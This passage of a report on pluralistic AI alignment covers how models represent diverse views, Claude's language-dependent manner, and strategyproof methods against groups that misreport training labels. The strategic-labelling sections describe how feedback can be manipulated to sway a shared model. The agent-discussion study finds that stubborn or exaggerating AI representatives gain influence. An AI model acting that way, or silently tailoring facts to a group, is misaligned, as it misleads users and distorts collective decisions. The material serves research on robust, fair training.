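Suppose 50% of people want many more car-free streets in their city, 30% want more with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton answer describes all three positions. A steerable model that is asked to prioritize people with limited mobility explains what that priority implies. A distributional model gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

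These aims affect individual users differently. In the example with two types of user, the distributional policy gives each response half the time and so averages 0.5, no better than any other shared policy. A steerable policy achieves 1 if each user names the right perspective. An Overton answer might be worth 0.8 to both types if each finds what it wants but also has to read the other side. This makes it attractive when the system doesn't know the user's group, but it can't be used when the system has to choose one action, such as keeping or removing a comment.

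Matching the overall distribution can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two percentages still matches the overall 50%, although it misrepresents both groups. Their review counts 38 cases in which a study pursued one of these aims for a defined human population. Distributional pluralism accounts for 18 of them, steerable pluralism for 16 and Overton pluralism for only 4. None of those four measured coverage separately for countries or subgroups, so there is little evidence on whether answers meant to be balanced include the views of smaller groups.

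### Developers' rules and what users get

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating its judgement. Anthropic says it mainly wants Claude to develop "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". The constitution names values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary across languages.

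OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the 2025 version tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda and to be objective by default, explicitly including on politically and culturally sensitive questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The latest update, on August 18, 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This matters because some contested questions rest on a false factual claim.

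A default of objectivity applies the same standard to every user, but a shared model can still treat groups differently without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, drawn in equal numbers from three Claude models and 20 languages. A Claude model labelled which of 339 values each response expressed. The researchers summarized the labels as positions on four scales, such as warmth versus rigour, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

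The largest differences between languages were in warmth and rigour. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to use humour and praise people's ideas. It expressed the most rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes these differences or how many of them are desirable. They may reflect the conversational norms of each language, or training may work less well in languages with less data. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values. The Decoder points out that the labels came from a model in the same family as the ones studied, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out language bias in the labelling. The study is good evidence that Claude's manner varies with language, but not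 that Claude gives speakers of different languages different facts.

### Stereotypes and disagreement within groups

A common objection to group-conditioned models is that they encourage stereotyping. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a demographic label by exaggerating differences that surveys of real people don't support. They think demographic labels are most useful for defining a population and checking how well a model serves it, and they advise against assuming that a group has one standard opinion.

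Group membership may also explain too little of the disagreement to make conditioning on it worthwhile. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 70% of one and 30% of the other want the first of two responses. Any shared policy gives 50% of users what they want, while giving each group its majority's choice satisfies 70%. If the shares are 55% and 45% instead, conditioning on the group satisfies only 55%. Letting people choose for themselves would satisfy everyone in both cases, without the system needing to know or guess their group.

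Smaller groups may be more uniform, but estimates of their preferences are less reliable, as are estimates of their error rates. A model that conditions on dozens of small groups can therefore treat them differently just because their samples differ by chance.

Letting people choose between responses is therefore usually better than inferring their group when they know what they want and choosing takes little effort. Group membership is more useful as a starting point for new users, provided they can see and change the setting. It is also useful for evaluation, because developers can check whether a personalized system serves one group worse than another even if the system never uses the group as an input.

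### Separate realities

Group-conditioned models could also leave people with different beliefs about the same facts. Two people might ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian. Anthropic notes that they may form different impressions of the plan's quality because Claude frames its assessment differently. More warmth may be welcome in one language and seem insincere in another, but the plan's chance of success doesn't depend on the language of the question.

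Methods that learn from preferences don't make this distinction by themselves. GLHF scores a response only by how much users like it, so if most of a group preferred a false answer, it would learn to give that group the answer more often. This problem hardly came up in the study of answers about the sky, because the simulated raters rarely liked the two false answers best. A developer can reduce the risk by removing false answers from the candidates before training. Tone, length, examples and recommendations that depend on a person's values can then vary between groups while factual claims stay the same.

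Separating facts from values is harder on political questions, where two answers can each be accurate but emphasize different facts. An Overton answer helps because everyone at least sees the other side's case. If a user asks for a particular perspective, the model can follow the request and say that other views exist. It is riskier for the model to infer the perspective without telling the user, because people who don't know an answer has been adapted to them have no reason to look for what it leaves out. Anthropic has not yet measured how the differences between languages affect users' trust or the quality of their decisions.

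## Groups that misreport their labels to sway the model

All the methods so far assume that groups report the labels they believe are right. But a group that knows its labels will shape a shared model can sometimes get a model that suits it better by reporting labels it doesn't believe.

### Averages and medians

Suppose two groups rate how offensive a kind of comment is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model outputs the average of their ratings, which minimizes their total squared error. Group 1's true rating is 0.6 and group 2's is 0. If both groups report honestly, the output is 0.3. If group 1 reports 1 instead, the output rises to 0.5. Group 1's squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.01, while group 2's rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

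The incentive to exaggerate comes from the output conflict. If both groups wanted 0.6, honest ratings would already give them that. Exaggeration can also make a conflict look worse than it is. Groups that want 0.6 and 0.4 would end up reporting 1 and 0, because each has a reason to cancel out the other's exaggeration. The output is 0.5 either way, but to the developer the groups now appear to disagree completely.

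Competition for something scarce can have the same effect. The fashion chain Zara forecast each store's demand partly from its manager's requests, and managers' pay depended largely on their own store's sales. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) quotes research by Caro and colleagues, who believed that managers often asked for more than they needed when a popular item was running short.

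A rule is strategyproof if honesty is each group's best choice whatever the others report. The median has this property. Suppose five groups want 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.36, and the group that wants 0.6 can raise it to 0.44 by reporting 1. The median is 0.3, and it stays there if that group reports 1. The group can only move the median down, by reporting less than 0.3, which takes it further from 0.6.

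*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) notes that the median also resists coalitions, since no set of groups can help one member by misreporting without hurting another. With an even number of reports, the rule must always take the lower of the middle two or always take the upper. Averaging them, as the usual definition of the median does, gives groups a reason to misreport again.

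The median's disadvantage is a higher squared error than the average's. In the example with five groups, its total squared error is only 4% higher. But if 51 of 100 groups want 0 and 49 want 1, the median is 0 and the total squared error is 49, compared with 25 for the average. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, show that the median never more than doubles the squared error and that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. If absolute error measures the harm, the median has no such disadvantage, because it minimizes total absolute error.

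### When minimizing total loss is proof against lying

Dekel and colleagues extend the question from single numbers to models. The agents supply the labels, and can be raters, stores or whole groups. Each agent has its own input distribution, wants one definite output for each input, and judges a model by its own risk, as the groups do throughout this report. The developer draws inputs from each agent's distribution, asks the agent to label them and fits a model to the reported labels. Agents can lie about the labels but not the inputs.

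If each agent cares about a single input, minimizing total absolute loss is strategyproof, even against coalitions, for any convex model class with a suitable rule for ties. Under absolute loss, a label's influence on the model doesn't depend on its distance from the model's output, so raising a label that is already above the output changes nothing. Under squared loss, the influence grows with distance. If two agents want 2 and 0 and the model must output one number, it outputs 1 when both report honestly, but the first agent can raise the output to 2 by reporting 4. Dekel and colleagues prove that every convex loss that grows faster than linearly has this problem, unless the model class can fit any set of labels perfectly.

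Absolute loss stops being strategyproof when agents label several inputs. Suppose the model must give the same output for every input, one agent's true labels are 1, 1 and 0, and another's are 0, 0 and 1. There are three of each label, and the tie-breaking rule picks 0, which is wrong for two of the first agent's three inputs. If that agent reports 1 for all three, the output becomes 1, which is wrong for only one of them. A group whose members disagree can therefore gain by reporting that they all agree.

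A method called project-and-fit removes this incentive by exaggerating each agent's labels for them. It finds the model that best fits each agent's own labels, replaces the agent's labels with that model's outputs, and then fits a shared model to the new labels. For constant outputs, and for straight lines through the origin, the method resists manipulation by coalitions, and its total absolute loss is at most three times the minimum. No strategyproof method without payments can guarantee less than three times the minimum. For straight lines that needn't pass through the origin, project-and-fit isn't strategyproof.

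Payments would remove each agent's incentive to misreport on its own, for any loss function. If each agent pays an amount equal to the other agents' losses, its own loss plus its payment equals everyone's total loss, and honest labels minimize that total. But coalitions can still manipulate the scheme, and collecting money from the people who label data is rarely practical.

### Choosing one group's classifier at random

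In *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012) study yes-or-no labels. In one example, managers label the same 1,000 emails to train a company's spam filter. The head of research thinks 90% of the sales department's messages are useless and marks all of them as spam, while the head of sales does the opposite. Meir and colleagues note that people may misreport labels even if they don't understand the algorithm, and that clumsy attempts still contaminate the data.

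They begin with a choice between only two classifiers, such as removing or keeping every comment of one kind. Their deterministic method counts all of a group's labels for whichever option most of them favour. Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of labels, and group 1 favours removal by a bare majority while group 2 unanimously wants to keep the comments. The options then tie. Removing the comments contradicts about 75% of the labels, while keeping them contradicts about 25%. The method can therefore make three times as many errors as the better classifier, but never more, and no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee a lower factor. Choosing each option with probability proportional to the square of the number of labels counted for it lowers the factor to two, the best that any random strategyproof method can guarantee.

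Deterministic methods do much worse when there are more classifiers to choose from, because their worst-case factor grows in proportion to the number of groups. A random dictator, which picks one group at random and uses the classifier that best fits its labels, does better. Groups can't gain by lying, because the chosen group already gets its best classifier and the others' labels have no effect.

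The method also limits the total error, provided that all groups care equally about the same inputs. Let $d$ be the share of inputs on which two sets of labels differ, $Y_i$ group $i$'s labels, $c_i$ its best classifier and $c^*$ the best classifier overall. If the draw picks group $i$, group $j$'s error is

$$d(c_i, Y_j) \;\le\; d(c_i, Y_i) + d(Y_i, c^*) + d(c^*, Y_j) \;\le\; 2\,d(Y_i, c^*) + d(c^*, Y_j).$$

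The second step holds because $c_i$ fits group $i$'s labels at least as well as $c^*$ does. Averaged over all choices of $i$ and $j$, the right-hand side is three times the lowest possible average error. With $n$ equally weighted groups, a more careful calculation lowers the factor to $3 - 2/n$, and no strategyproof method can guarantee a smaller one. If each group has an available classifier that fits its labels perfectly, $d(c_i, Y_i)$ is zero and the factor falls to $2 - 2/n$.

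The argument needs shared inputs because $d$ must mean the same thing to every group. Two spam filters that differ only on sales messages are nearly identical to someone who gets few of them and very different to someone who gets many. Meir and colleagues found earlier that without some such restriction, a method effectively cannot be both strategyproof and close to optimal. When groups disagree about outputs, identical inputs maximize the loss from using one model, but they also make honest labels easier to get.

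The guarantee covers only the expected error, so a single random draw can still give one group everything it wants. It also doesn't stop groups from misreporting to help each other. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a classifier must flag a fixed number of items, no method with a finite worst-case factor can prevent a coalition from misreporting in a way that helps one member and leaves the others no worse off.

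### More coefficients and outside advice

Chen, Podimata and colleagues showed that minimizing absolute loss still resists coalitions of misreporting agents when the developer gives agents different fixed weights or adds a convex penalty for complexity. They left open how much squared error a strategyproof linear regression must add. Huang and colleagues settled this in September 2026 for agents who each report one label. With $d$ coefficients, the squared error is at worst $d + 1$ times the minimum, whereas the best earlier guarantee grew with the number of agents. Their method minimizes absolute error, giving more weight to inputs where the model's prediction can change most easily.

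If agents want to minimize their expected absolute error, a random method lowers the factor to $2 - 1/(\lceil d/2 \rceil + 1)$, which is 1.83 for ten coefficients. The method picks about half as many agents as there are coefficients. Among the models that fit those agents' labels exactly, it selects the one with the smallest squared error over all agents. The chosen agents can't improve on a perfect fit, and the others have limited influence. If agents want to minimize squared error instead, the factor stays at 11.

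A developer may also have its own estimate of the best model, such as a forecast from past sales. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, use this estimate as advice by adding copies of it to the data in project-and-fit. Without advice, the total loss is at most three times the minimum. If the number of copies is 60% of the number of labels, this bound falls to 1.5 times when the estimate is right but rises to nine times when it is badly wrong. Advice is much riskier in classification with three or more options. If a random strategyproof method uses advice to beat the usual factor, its factor can grow in proportion to the number of agents when the advice is wrong.

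### Strategic feedback for language models

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask the same question about reward learning from comparisons. They assume each labeller values a response by a weighted sum of its features. A dishonest labeller chooses as if their weights were different.

Suppose one labeller values only warmth and another only detail. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on detail. A developer who picks the response with the higher total value should choose A, which totals 1 against B's 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike detail as much as they like warmth, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. The first labeller's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, the worst-group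 method described earlier. In the worst case, a single labeller can reduce the average value from nearly the maximum to nearly zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature nobody values.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that preventing such lies completely can greatly reduce the average value to labellers. With $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method can be limited to $1/k$ of the best achievable average. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always pick one particular voter's favourite or have at most two possible winners. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice has an average value of 0.99, but following any one labeller gives an average of about 0.1. The random dictator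 did better in classification because if one classifier is close to every group's labels, the groups' labels must be close to each other. Rewards lack this property, since labellers can all value one response highly even when each one's favourite is worth almost nothing to the others.

The trade-off is milder if the model can adjust each feature independently, for example by making a response warmer without making it less detailed. For this case, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the labellers' estimated weights for each feature and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per labeller. This requires each labeller's comparisons to cover the whole range of possible policies.

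The bound on lost welfare is roughly $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring constants. With ten features and 100 labellers, each labeller would have to make ten million comparisons to reduce the second term to 0.1. The first term also holds only if the median is close to the average, which isn't the case when preferences are skewed. Suppose 60% of labellers slightly prefer short responses, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% strongly prefer long ones, with a weight of 1. The average then favours long responses while the median favours short ones, however many labellers there are. The results are theorems about linear rewards, so they don't show how much strategic labelling harms real language models.

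### AI agents that argue for people

People can also influence a shared decision through how their views are presented. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with four other agents. Another AI model drafts the group's policy and revises it as the agents talk. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy.

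The researchers ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people and randomly varied six things about each agent, including its instructions, its place in the speaking order and its language model. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one the person wanted, from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (identical). Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state the preferred budget in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and those running on Claude Opus 5 had the most. Telling agents to be more analytical had no detectable effect.

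A second experiment, with 6,000 discussions and only Gemini models, found the same pattern for instructions and speaking order. The table shows its estimates.

| Change | Effect on the match, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One point less cooperative on a ten-point scale | +0.34 |
| Stating the preferred budget in numbers | +2.45 |
| Stating exaggerated numbers | +2.12 |
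| Speaking one place later | +0.44 |

The baseline for the last two instructions is giving no numbers. Exaggeration was no better than honest numbers here and significantly worse in the main experiment, so people had little reason to lie about their budget in this system. They did benefit from having a wordy or stubborn agent. Going from five words per message to 100 added about 3.4 points. For comparison, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes when their agent took part than when it didn't. The experiments don't show whether these advantages would disappear if everyone gave their agent the same instructions.

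Anthis and colleagues also had 746 Americans try the system. They rated their satisfaction with it at 6.9 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI model. Those with less cooperative agents leaned more towards being represented, which suggests that people would choose such agents if they could. Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

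### Paid annotators and organized groups

Most of this theory assumes that the people who supply labels care about the resulting model. Paid annotators usually have less reason to care, because their pay doesn't depend on how the model behaves and one annotator among 1,000 can move an average on a 0-to-1 scale by at most 0.001. Carelessness is probably a bigger problem than deliberate misreporting, given the finding cited earlier that annotators answer inconsistently about a quarter of the time.

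Paid annotators can still have strong opinions. Dekel and colleagues imagine a hired rater who loves animals and marks down the carmaker's website for the search "Jaguar". A small pool also gives each annotator more influence. The 18 annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus supplied at least 4,600 labels each on average, enough for one determined person to affect what a model learns. Developers who drop annotators for often disagreeing with the rest can also encourage misreporting, because the safest answer is then the one the majority is likely to give.

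The evidence of misreporting comes from people who had something to gain. Besides the Zara managers, Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Perote and colleagues in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof way of fitting a line. Organized groups are more like these people than like hired annotators, because they use the model themselves and can coordinate their labels. Methods that give more weight to badly served groups are especially vulnerable to misreporting, since a group can gain weight by reporting labels that make its losses look high. When such groups supply the feedback, drawing labellers at random from each group is safer than accepting volunteers, because an organized faction can't decide how many of its members take part.
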